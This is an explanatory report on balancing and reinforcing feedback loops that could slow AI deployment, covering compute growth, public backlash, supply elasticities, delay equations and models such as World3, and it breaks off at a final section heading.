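# Self-limiting feedback loops that could slow or redirect AI deployment

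## What is growing, and what could slow it

In a self-limiting feedback loop, the growth of something creates pressure against its further growth. Ecologists use the idea to explain why animal populations level off. This report applies it to AI deployment, meaning the use of AI in the world, which analysts measure by installed computing capacity, users, spending or tasks done. Deployment uses electricity and unsettles people whose work it changes, and the reactions may slow or redirect it.

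Data centers, the buildings full of chips on which AI models run, are a clear example of such a loop. When a company builds one outside a town, the local utility has to buy more power and string new lines, and it spreads part of the cost over all its customers. Their bills rise. Residents blame the data center and complain at the county hearing, and when the next company applies for a permit, the county board refuses it. The first step, the extra demand for power, is well supported. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state. The later steps are less certain. The utility might charge the data center for the new lines, or residents might blame something else for their bills. The company might also build in the next county, in which case the refusal would move AI deployment without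 reducing it.

### Loops, limits and shocks

The chain from data center to refused permit is a balancing loop, in which growth produces a pressure that reduces growth. Engineers also call this negative feedback, where "negative" means that the loop opposes the change, not that it is bad. In a reinforcing loop, growth produces more growth. For example, an AI company sells access to a good model, spends the revenue on chips, trains a better model and sells more access. The two kinds can be distinguished by tracing an increase at any point around the loop to see whether it comes back as a further increase or as a decrease. Both kinds can run through the same company at once, and an observer sees only the net result, so a balancing loop may be acting even when growth is fast.

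A thermostat is a household example of a balancing loop. When the room gets warmer than the chosen temperature, the thermostat switches the furnace off until the room cools. Nobody has chosen a target for AI, however, and the pressure from electricity bills need not hold growth at any particular level. It may only slow growth slightly. A thermostat also reacts within minutes, while years can pass between the planning of a data center and the vote that stops the next one. Whether growth slows gently or goes too far and then falls depends on how strong the pressure is and how late it arrives.

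Two other kinds of obstacle can be mistaken for balancing loops. A fixed limit, such as the amount of text people had written before chatbots existed, is there whether or not AI grows. A shock is an outside event that slows AI but isn't caused by AI's growth, such as a war that closes Taiwan's chip factories. If AI growth halved tomorrow, the pressure from a balancing loop would ease, perhaps after a lag. The stock of old human text would stay the same size, and developers would exhaust it later. Whether the war happened would not depend on the slowdown. Real obstacles often mix these kinds. Chip supply is a fixed limit in any given month, but AI's own demand makes chips scarce, and the resulting high prices pay for new factories.

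### Four quantities under one name

"AI growth" can mean growth in computing capacity, use, spending or capability, and these do not move together.

Capacity is the easiest to count. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was roughly sixfold. The drop partly reflects the end of that unusual surge, so it is not in itself evidence of a balancing loop. There are some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

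Those figures describe new chips. The installed total includes all past additions, so it responds late when new additions change. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts its growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page gives 2.6-fold for the latest year, as of November 2026. Even the lower figure means that the chips sold in one year had 1.6 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold before them.

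No single measure captures AI use. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI help rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. In an extreme case, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. That pace cannot last, because it would multiply the value about 4,000 times in a year.

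The same Epoch AI page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing costs are growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending by the large cloud companies that build most of the data centers started much higher and has grown more slowly. Their capital expenditure has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which works out to 50 to 60 percent a year.

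Capability is the hardest of the four to quantify. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time the people needed. The name is misleading, because a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours or that it can do every job that takes a person two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

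In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete (their time horizon) doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of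 2.3 in either direction.

How far the trend carries over into ordinary work is disputed. The update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap grew between June and October. This is a serious problem for inferring deployment from capability charts, because customers pay for work that is highly reliable under messy conditions.

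### Why slower building need not mean slower capability

Eightfold growth in task length can't be compared directly with 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so it makes more sense to compare each rate with its own past. Growth in new capacity is well below its 2023 rate. Capability growth has sped up, at least at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Public models show a similar pattern. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which also reported the nine-month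 doubling of new capacity, noted that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of general capability in November, above the earlier trend line. However, the speed-up Epoch AI has documented is mostly in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers.

Computing power, AI capability and deployment can grow at different rates for several reasons. A chip's raw speed is a poor guide to how much useful work it does. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Software is also improving, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. A developer short of chips may also raise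 its prices or ration its free users while protecting the share that goes to research. In that case, a shortage of data centers would slow deployment but have almost no effect on capability.

Conversely, a court that barred chatbots from giving medical advice would reduce their use without reducing the number of chips or stopping the models from improving. A claim that some pressure "will slow AI" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which quantity would slow.

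### The argument that fast progress slows itself

*Homeostatic AI Progress* (Leicht, 2025) is the fullest statement of the idea that AI progress restrains itself. The title borrows the term for how a body keeps its temperature steady. Leicht argues that when AI development suddenly speeds up, AI meets more friction in companies, the chip market and politics, and that this friction in turn affects development. Leicht compares this to the law of physics that friction rises in proportion to load. The comparison is apt, and it limits the conclusion, because such friction slows a moving object more as the object gets heavier but never reverses its direction. Accordingly, Leicht gives no fixed number of years to add to a forecast.

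One channel is strain inside the companies. A release that goes viral, as image generation in GPT-4o did, forces the developer to serve a flood of new users and, over time, to hire people for reliability, marketing, legal work and management. Research organizations seldom stay inventive through such growth, and Leicht pointed to Bell Labs and RAND, whose great periods ended. Newer, nimbler rivals will not easily replace the incumbents, which hold long contracts for scarce chips. The leading developers also cannot leave sales to others, since they want to own the products built on their models. Leicht rated this the weakest of the three effects, and the record since then supports that rating. Anthropic's annualized computing bill is now about 90 times its 2023 level, and METR found its research speeding up.

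Computing power is the second channel. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so the decisions of 2025 largely fixed the supply of 2027. If models improve quickly in the meantime, customers want more of them, and developers have to move chips from research to serving users. Rental prices for chips go up as well, which hurts anyone planning a large training run. Leicht doubted that efficiency would rescue the developers. Users with high stakes want the best model, which is the expensive one, and the arithmetic of growth is unforgiving: if prices fall threefold in a year while agents work on tasks twice as long and people use them twice as often, demand for computing has quadrupled and outrun the saving. The premise of scarcity still looks sound, since demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, according to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute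 crunch coming?*

Leicht emphasized politics most in the third channel, public backlash. People will see machines do things they thought only humans did, including their own trades, and politicians will win votes by appealing to their anger. The speed of the change matters more than its eventual size. Weaving was mechanized suddenly, which set off violent uprisings, while farm work was mechanized slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs, and for institutions to adapt. For forecasting, this implies that a pressure that depends on speed will fade once growth steadies, a point Leicht did not draw out. Electricity bills depend more on how much capacity a region already has, so they could stay high after building stopped.

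An entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI forecasts had made a more drastic version of the backlash argument. The contest asked whether artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2043. The essay argued that moral stigma could cut off talent and money, which most forecasters assume will keep flowing because they see technical difficulty as the main uncertainty. In its account, people who feel harmed by something tend to treat it as evil, and the stigma spreads to whoever is associated with it. Researchers would leave for other computing jobs that do not shame their families. Investors would drop AI companies as some now drop tobacco, suppliers would refuse to deal with them, and formal laws would follow. One likely trigger was mass unemployment among lawyers, accountants and other professionals, who have the education and the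 time to organize. Others were sexual and violent uses of AI.

So far, investors have kept funding AI. This is only weak evidence against the essay, which allowed two decades for the backlash and expected the effects of unemployment within five to twenty years. A stronger objection is that many stigmatized industries survive, and few of them have offered their customers as much as AI does. Still, forecasters should consider that a friendly government cannot repeal stigma as it could a regulation.

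### Rivalry, automated research and unreleased models

Critics of the self-restraint argument usually begin with competition between states. If the United States and China believe that the more advanced AI will decide their rivalry, each government may reserve chips for research and ignore its voters' complaints. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, describes such a race. Leicht replied that governments, like companies, must choose between research and use. Leicht argued that a system good enough to justify a national effort is also good enough for the armed forces to use at once, and that a state that kept researching instead would let its rival have better-equipped troops for a time. Leicht also expected an American administration elected on jobs to crack down on AI, and thought that if it did not, a Democratic candidate in 2028 or the state governments would take up the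 cause. The reply is more convincing about chips than about politics. Military use of AI does take computing power from research, but a government in a race can override a county board, and some voters will accept higher bills if they fear China more.

AI that speeds up its own research is a bigger threat to the argument, because this reinforcing loop could move faster than any limit that depends on the pace of elections and construction. In 2025 Leicht was skeptical. Many companies already employed large numbers of good engineers without making any great advance, so adding artificial ones might not help much, and past breakthroughs had mostly opened new ways to spend computing power. Events have weakened the first point. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing AI research, and it observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that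 would prevent further acceleration. The second point is harder to judge from outside, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Research agents also need chips. If their use keeps climbing as it has at OpenAI, they will compete with paying customers for the same machines, which is the conflict over computing power that Leicht described. Leicht conceded that the argument would not persuade readers who expect software alone to produce an explosion in capability.

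Developers could also keep their best systems to themselves, which would leave them with no new users to serve and give the public less to resent. Leicht answered that the sums developers need are approaching a sizable share of large countries' economic output, and that investors and governments will not keep providing them for systems whose effects nobody can see. That seems right about total secrecy, but developers hold stronger models internally, as the METR assessment of Anthropic made plain, while selling slightly weaker ones that bring in revenue and keep investors interested. The public reacts to what it can see, so capability may get somewhat ahead of the reaction.

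AI might also ease the bottlenecks by improving chip manufacturing or by helping public institutions support people through the transition. Leicht found this more plausible than an escape from computing constraints altogether, because earlier technologies greatly increased factory output and what governments could do. Leicht thought easing the bottlenecks would be hard and could take a while, but that if the whole argument turned out to be wrong, this would be a likely reason.

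## How to model a feedback and test whether it binds

Leicht described several kinds of friction but did not measure them. A forecaster who wants to know whether one of them will hold AI back has to work out how hard it pushes, how late it arrives and what companies will do about it. It helps to take the steps in this order:

1. Name the quantity that grows, with its unit and its place, such as installed computing capacity in Virginia.
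2. Write down each causal link and give it a plus or minus sign.
3. Check that the chain returns to the quantity named at the start.
4. Estimate the strength of the loop.
5. Estimate its delay.
6. List the adaptations open to companies and governments.
7. State in advance what observation would show that the feedback binds, meaning that removing it would noticeably raise the amount or growth of AI deployment.

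Much of this comes from system dynamics, a field that explains how something changes over time by studying the loops inside it.

### Signs and closed chains

A link gets a plus sign if a rise in the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign if it leaves the effect lower. In the data-center example, more capacity raises power demand (+), which raises bills (+), which bring complaints (+), which lead to refused permits (+), which reduce capacity (−). A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing if it has an even number, including zero.

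The chain must also return to where it began. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) defines a loop as a closed path from a variable back to itself that includes at least one quantity that accumulates, such as installed chips. A refused permit closes the loop within the county, but not necessarily worldwide. Chains that run through public opinion often break before closing. Even if a poll shows that most people dislike AI, that dislike doesn't slow deployment until a customer, legislator or judge acts on it.

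### The strength of a loop

Loops that run through a price are the easiest to quantify. Suppose that customers buy this much computing at price P:

Q = A·P^(−d)

The exponent d is the elasticity of demand: a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by about d percent. A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the quality of the models. Suppose also that suppliers offer this much:

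Q = B·P^s

Here s is the elasticity of supply, and B stands for everything else that affects supply, such as the number of chip factories. The price settles where the two quantities are equal:

P = (A/B)^(1/(s+d))

Putting this price back into the supply equation gives the amount that changes hands:

Q = A^(s/(s+d)) · B^(d/(s+d))

If better models raise demand by 1 percent at every price while B stays the same, customers end up buying only s/(s+d) percent more, because the higher price puts off the rest. Loop strength, or G, expresses this as a single number, defined so that a share 1/(1+G) of the growth survives. Setting 1/(1+G) equal to s/(s+d) gives

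G = d/s

Tracing the effects around the loop gives the same answer. Buying 1 percent more raises the price by 1/s percent, and each 1 percent increase in price reduces purchases by d percent.

Animal Charity Evaluators uses supply and demand curves in the same way to estimate what share of a fall in demand becomes a fall in the quantity sold. It treats both curves as straight lines, which is reasonable because it considers only small shifts. But demand for computing can multiply within a year or two, so there is little reason to expect elasticities to stay constant over such a range.

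Elasticities also change with time. Suppose that d is 0.6 and that suppliers can do little in the first year, so s is only 0.2. Then G is 3, a quarter of the growth survives, and a tenfold increase in demand raises the quantity sold by a factor of 1.8. If suppliers have built new factories five years later and s has risen to 2, G is 0.3 and the same increase in demand raises the quantity by a factor of 5.9. These numbers are invented, but supply often becomes more elastic over time, so an estimate of G is of little use without the date it applies to.

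Price restrains growth in the short run, but learning can later make it reinforce growth. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total past output doubles. If the cost of computing falls by 20 percent per doubling and d is 1, a 1 percent rise in demand eventually raises sales by about 1.5 percent.

A loop that runs through votes or lawsuits has no supply curve, but G is still the product of the strengths of its links. If a 10 percent rise in capacity raises bills by 1 percent, that link has a strength of 0.1, and the whole loop is weak unless later links amplify the effect. With four links, each known only to within a factor of two, the estimate of G could be off by a factor of about 4 if the errors are independent, and by 16 if they are all in the same direction. For political loops, G is therefore better given as a range than as a single figure. Even a range assumes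 that the response is roughly proportional, but a county board may ignore complaints for years and then refuse every application.

### What delay does

The strengths of the links multiply around a loop, but their delays add. The standard way to study the effect is the delayed logistic equation:

dD/dt = rD(t)(1 − D(t−τ)/K)

D is deployment, such as installed computing capacity. It grows at rate r when there is no pressure. The pressure at any moment depends on deployment a time τ earlier, and growth stops when that earlier deployment equals K. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed the equation in 1948 with water fleas in mind. Ruan (2006) explains in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* that a water flea's brood depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed. By the time they hatch, other broods may have used up the room.

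Close to K, the equation simplifies. If x is the small gap between D and K, then dx/dt = −r·x(t−τ), so the system is always correcting an old gap. Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) gives λ + r·e^(−λτ) = 0, or equivalently

λτ·e^(λτ) = −rτ

Only the product rτ matters, so fast growth has the same effect as a long delay. Rao and Preetish (2012), in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation*, derive two thresholds from this. For real numbers the left side never falls below −1/e, so D can approach K smoothly only if rτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Above that, D swings around K. The swings die out if rτ is below π/2 (about 1.57) and continue indefinitely beyond it.

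If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, r is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.92. The thresholds then correspond to these delays:

| rτ | Delay at 2.5-fold annual growth | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | Less than about 5 months | Smooth approach to K |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | About 5 to 21 months | Overshoot, then swings that die out |
| Above 1.57 | More than about 21 months | Swings that continue |

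A pressure that arrives after 0.3 years, as a rise in chip rental prices might, gives an rτ of about 0.27, and capacity levels off smoothly. A delay of 3 years, which is plausible for a pressure that depends on elections and construction schedules, gives 2.75. Capacity then keeps growing for three years after it passes K, and if it started from a small base, it first peaks at about six times K. Capital spending by the large cloud companies grows more slowly, at 50 to 60 percent a year, so the same three-year delay gives an rτ between 1.2 and 1.4, and the swings in spending would die out.

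The thresholds describe behavior near K, but AI may be starting far below it. In 1955, E. M. Wright conjectured that the system settles at K from any starting point as long as rτ is below π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) confirmed this.

*Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (Baker and Röst, 2019) reports biologists' main objection to Hutchinson's equation, which is that it has no separate terms for births and deaths and that Hutchinson put in the delay without deriving it from a mechanism. An experiment on blowflies shows that the equation can imply the wrong delay. The flies' numbers rose and fell in a cycle of about 40 days. According to Ruan, fitting Hutchinson's equation to that cycle implies a delay of 9 days, but the actual delay was about 15. A later equation with separate births and deaths gave the right figure. Some other delayed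 versions of the logistic equation cannot sustain swings, and the one that Baker and Röst derived from the behavior of cells always settles down, though sometimes after a long series of swings. Measuring a delay directly, from the dates of applications, hearings and votes, is therefore safer than inferring it from the shape of a growth curve.

For data centers, construction and retirement correspond to births and deaths. Once capacity reaches six times K, Hutchinson's equation eventually has it shrinking fast enough to remove 99 percent of it within a year. Refusing permits could not cause such a drop, because it stops only new construction, and existing chips keep running until they wear out. If the pressure on construction is delayed, capacity would more plausibly stay flat for a long time. Delayed pressure on use could cause a sharper fall, since a court or regulator can order a company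 to switch off a service.

An immediate pressure can also dampen the swings that a delayed one causes. Ruan shows that a population facing both will settle, however long the delay, if the immediate pressure is at least as strong as the delayed one. If it is half as strong, the threshold for lasting swings rises from 1.57 to about 3.6, and the three-year delay would then produce swings that die out. A model that includes political backlash, which is delayed, but omits chip prices, which act immediately, would therefore exaggerate the danger of a boom and bust.

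Reinforcing loops have delays too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies AI that helps to build better AI and distinguishes the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes, from the time capability takes to double. A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but half the generation time. Ord shows that if the generation time cannot shrink toward zero, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain from each cycle. Forecasters can also use generation times to compare loops. If AI research completes a cycle in six months and the political response takes three years, developers will complete six cycles before the first response arrives.

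### Losing capacity and losing growth

A feedback can remove a fixed share of capacity or it can lower the growth rate, and the long-run consequences are very different. Suppose that capacity doubles every T months and that a feedback permanently removes a fraction f of it. Capacity then follows (1−f)·2^(t/T) and reaches any given level late. The time lost is the time that growth needs to make up the missing factor:

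time lost = T·log2(1/(1−f))

If capacity doubles every 9 months, losing 30 percent of it sets capacity back by about 4.6 months. Losing half causes a delay of 9 months, and losing 90 percent causes a delay of two and a half years. These delays do not get longer over time. If capacity doubled only every two years, losing 30 percent would cause a delay of about a year.

If the feedback instead lengthens the doubling time from 9 months to 12, capacity falls behind by a quarter of the elapsed time, or 9 months after three years and 18 months after six. After about a year and a half, the slower growth has set capacity back further than the 30 percent loss. A constant-rate tax on computing would cause a fixed loss. Demand that keeps growing while supply responds weakly would lower the growth rate for as long as the weak response lasts.

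Economists make the same distinction about education. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, explains that in older growth models, a permanent improvement in skills raises a country's income level but raises its growth rate only temporarily. In later models, it can raise the growth rate permanently if the skills help people produce new knowledge. AI capacity may act like skills in the later models, because developers use chips for research as well as for serving customers. If a 30 percent loss of capacity fell mainly on research, it could slow the improvement of AI models, and the formula would then understate the time lost.

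### Adaptations and the test for binding

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor record, mostly because forecasters left out adaptation. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, cites a 1999 Forbes article that expected personal computers and the internet to use nearly half of America's electricity within a decade. The actual share in the mid-2000s was a few percent. Worldwide, data centers' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose 56 percent in the next five years, and then barely grew for some time. Companies had learned to run many programs on one server, improved their cooling, and moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient data centers.

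Some adaptations can make a feedback loop look stronger than it is. If data centers can readily switch from the grid to their own gas turbines, a small rise in grid prices will make them buy much less grid power. The loop looks strong because demand for grid power is very elastic, but AI deployment hardly changes because the computing continues on turbine power. The model should therefore estimate the loop's effect on the quantity named at the start, which here is AI deployment.

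When several pressures act at once, the next question is which matters most. Economists who advise poor countries have long faced this question, since almost everything in a poor country seems to need fixing. Growth diagnostics, a method Rodrik developed with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco, starts from the idea that some constraints bind more than others. The most binding constraint is the one whose removal would yield the most growth, and Santos and Hani stress that this judgment is always relative to the other constraints. For example, schooling expanded greatly in Ghana after 1970, yet income per person stagnated, while Thailand's income boomed despite less progress in schooling. Two countries are too few to prove it, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of schooling was not the main constraint on Ghana's growth.

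Removing one constraint allows growth only until the next one binds. Suppose there is enough power for 60 percent of the data centers companies want to build, and enough chips for 80 percent. Companies build 60 percent. Extra chips would not raise that figure, so chips do not bind. Unlimited power would raise construction to 80 percent, a gain of one third, at which point chips would become the limit. A forecaster who compared the 60 percent with the original plans would overestimate the effect of the power shortage.

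In that example, chips would be waiting in warehouses. If chips were the scarcer input, powered buildings would be standing empty. A high price is weaker evidence, because a pressure can raise costs without changing how much anybody builds. The best evidence comes from comparing places where a pressure begins or ends with similar places that see no change, and the comparison has to account for activity that may have moved elsewhere. If one county bans data centers and the next county gains all of them, comparing the two would suggest a large effect, even though total capacity stayed the same. The prediction also needs a size and a date, for example that national construction will fall at least 10 percent short of planned orders within two years. Otherwise almost any slowdown will seem to confirm it.

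A forecaster using a computer model can test whether a loop binds by switching it off and running the model again. Schoenberg and colleagues offer a complementary measure that needs no second run. At each time step, their method calculates how much of the change in one variable comes from the change in another, then multiplies these scores around each loop. A loop, or a group of loops, is dominant over a period if it accounts for at least half of the change in the model's accumulating quantities. A balancing loop can bind without being dominant. For example, one that cuts growth from threefold to 2.5-fold a year binds even though reinforcing loops still dominate. The method also gives a score of zero to any link from a variable that is not changing, though Schoenberg and colleagues note that such a variable can still shape the result. A permanent ban would score zero for this reason, so forecasters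 still need the switch-off test.

### What existing models of AI include

A few research groups have published models of AI's growth with explicit feedback loops. The most accessible is En-ROADS, a climate simulator from the nonprofit Climate Interactive and MIT's business school. Climate Interactive announced in *New in En-ROADS* (July 2026) that users could simulate data centers.

En-ROADS has three reinforcing loops for data centers. Using AI reveals new applications, experience makes computing cheaper, and higher productivity from AI enlarges the economy that buys computing. The two balancing loops run through the cost of data centers and the energy they need per computation. The cost loop weakens as companies learn to build more cheaply. In the baseline, data centers' electricity use grows by less than 3 percent a year, from about 810 terawatt-hours in 2026 to nearly 6,500 in 2100.

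Climate Interactive's simulator lets users vary the strength of most of these loops over wide ranges, which is good practice because anyone can test which assumptions matter. The baseline sets the productivity loop to zero because the effect is so uncertain. The efficiency loop shows why it is important to first name the quantity a loop is supposed to limit. In the simulator, faster gains in efficiency reduce electricity use, but they also make computing cheaper and so encourage more of it.

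There are two reasons for caution. The first is that Climate Interactive also cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, without explaining why its own figure for 2026 is two thirds higher. The second, which matters more for forecasting AI, is that none of the loops includes voters, regulators or courts. Climate Interactive notes that data centers can strain local grids and raise their neighbors' bills, but leaves these effects out of the simulator. En-ROADS has one more balancing loop, in which emissions warm the climate and the damage lowers the income that pays for computing. That loop must be very weak, because data centers cause only about 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and the damage takes decades.

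*Feeding the Machine* describes a 2025 model from the Norwegian company DNV that covers physical supply in more detail. The model has five reinforcing and four balancing loops, runs from 1980 to 2060, and treats AI and general computing separately. The share of desired data centers that companies can build is the smaller of two ratios: available power to required power, and available chips to required chips. This is the rule in the example above, which makes it easy to test whether a limit binds. In the main run, data centers' energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060 despite large gains in efficiency, but the grid can add up to 15 gigawatts a year and does not bind. When Özgün and colleagues reduced the available grid power to 50 and 25 percent, a shortage began to appear in the 2030s and cut the growth of AI data centers, while general computing was almost unaffected.

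The grid result is useful as a conditional forecast that AI is what will be held back if power grows that slowly. The timing is less convincing. In the model, AI's power capacity overtakes that of general computing in the 2040s, whereas the International Energy Agency expects AI-focused data centers to use about half of all data-center electricity by 2030. If AI grows faster than the model assumes, the grid will limit it sooner.

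The signs in the written description also seem to conflict. It says that both additional computing capacity and a larger market for computing narrow the gap between demand and supply, which cannot be true if the gap is simply demand minus supply. The equations may still be correct, but a reader cannot confirm from the description that the price loop is balancing. The DNV model also leaves government regulation outside its boundary, so it can show what a grid shortage would do, but not whether angry customers would cause one by blocking new power lines.

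*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a diagram of competition between states, includes politics, though mostly as a force for growth. When a country runs short of electricity, water, chips or skilled workers, its government invests in more, and each of these takes a different time to arrive. A country with plenty of chips may therefore still have to wait for electricity. Governments may also attack a rival's supplies. In this diagram, a strike on a data center is part of a balancing loop because the rival's growing power provokes it, whereas most forecasters would treat the strike as a shock. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to level off in an S-shaped curve, but they assume that shape rather than calculate it, since the diagram has no numbers yet.

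*Limits to AI Growth* (2025) has the broadest scope but is the least useful for prediction. It identifies six barriers: diminishing returns to scale, data shortages, doubtful profits, energy shortages, accountability for environmental damage, and organized resistance. Its arrow diagrams connect these barriers and show how a remedy can make things worse. For example, developers who run out of human text may train on AI-generated text, which lowers the quality of the data available to everyone.

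The paper's most valuable observation is that social and environmental harms "do not currently feed back into the growth loop", despite protests, lawsuits and campaigns against data centers, because nothing makes companies answer for them. This applies the closure check properly and gives forecasters something specific to watch for, namely laws or court rulings that make harm costly to the companies that cause it. The paper also states, less carefully, that limits to performance, data and energy already prevent further scaling, yet installed computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in the latest year. These limits may have slowed growth, but the diagrams cannot show by how much without estimates of their strength.

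The same gap weakens the paper's warning of overshoot and collapse, which rests on one additional arrow, from the level of activity to the environment's capacity to support it. If that effect is weak or its delay is short, the same diagram is compatible with a gentle slowdown. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report from which the paper takes its title and central idea, did attach numbers to its arrows, in a computer model named World3.

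## What the Limits to Growth dispute showed about forecasting limits

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed by Dennis Meadows, built World3 for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, officials and businesspeople worried about humanity's long-term future. Donella Meadows was first author of the popular account, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, 1972). Critics attacked the book at once, and the argument has gone on for more than fifty years. It concerns food, metals and pollution rather than computing, but enough time has passed to check some of the claims on both sides.

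### Why World3 overshoots

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive its growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output to invest in further factories. Deaths and the wearing out of machines act as balancing loops, which get stronger as food runs short, pollution builds up or ore gets poorer. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), the program has about 150 equations, but only 12 track accumulating quantities such as people and capital. Most of the others carry information between sectors, and more than 400 constants and starting values determine how strongly each part responds.

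In the standard run, people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. The MIT team gave this simulated world enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. That sounds generous, but use grows. If it grows at a rate r, a stock worth S years of current use lasts for

t = ln(1 + rS)/r

At 4 percent growth a year, a 250-year stock lasts 60 years. Doubling the stock to 500 years adds only 16 more.

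Industry in the model declines before the resources are gone. As the best ores run out, companies have to put more of their capital into mining, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually companies can't replace machines as fast as they wear out. The industrial base shrinks, and farms lose the fertilizer, pesticides and fuel they depend on. Population keeps rising for a while, because the large generation already born has children of its own and ideas about family size take a generation or two to change. Then shortages of food and medical care raise the death rate.

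The overshoot requires growth, a limit and a delay together, as in the delayed logistic equation. In that equation the limit K is fixed, so the population can swing back towards it. In World3, overshoot uses up the resources themselves, so there is no old level to return to and the standard run ends in collapse instead of a series of swings.

Meadows and colleagues at MIT also tested the effect of a late response. A set of policies, including two-child families and a stop to industrial expansion, kept their simulated world stable if people adopted them in 1975, but failed if people waited until 2000. During those 25 extra years of growth, the simulated world used about as many resources as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 if people had acted early.

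More resources did not prevent the collapse either. When the team doubled the resource stock, industry grew larger until pollution stopped its growth. Pollution also stopped growth when the team assumed abundant nuclear power and extensive recycling. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter allowed growth to continue until farmland ran short. Relieving one constraint helped only until growth reached the next, just as extra power for data centers would help only until chips became the limit.

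### What the book predicted

*The Limits to Growth* concluded that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years", or by about 2072. The MIT team described the exact timing as "not meaningful" and left the vertical scales off their graphs. Turner (2008) refuted the common claim, which had appeared in scientific journals, textbooks and newspapers, that the book predicted global collapse or the exhaustion of resources by 2000. Part of the confusion may come from the book's table of known reserves, which listed petroleum as lasting 20 years if consumption kept growing, or 50 years if the true reserves were also five times as large.

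*The Limits to Growth* forecast that, without major change, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century". Many readers also estimated dates from the book's curves. According to Resilience, a website about sustainability, industrial output in the standard run starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

Some of the dates in the team's 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, can already be checked. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, obtained the program from the team and reported that in its basic scenario, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent over three decades. Production per person rose over those decades instead. The team could answer that it never meant the dates as predictions, which is consistent with what it wrote in 1972, but that leaves a forecaster with very little to use before the final deadline.

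### What steady technical progress does to the result

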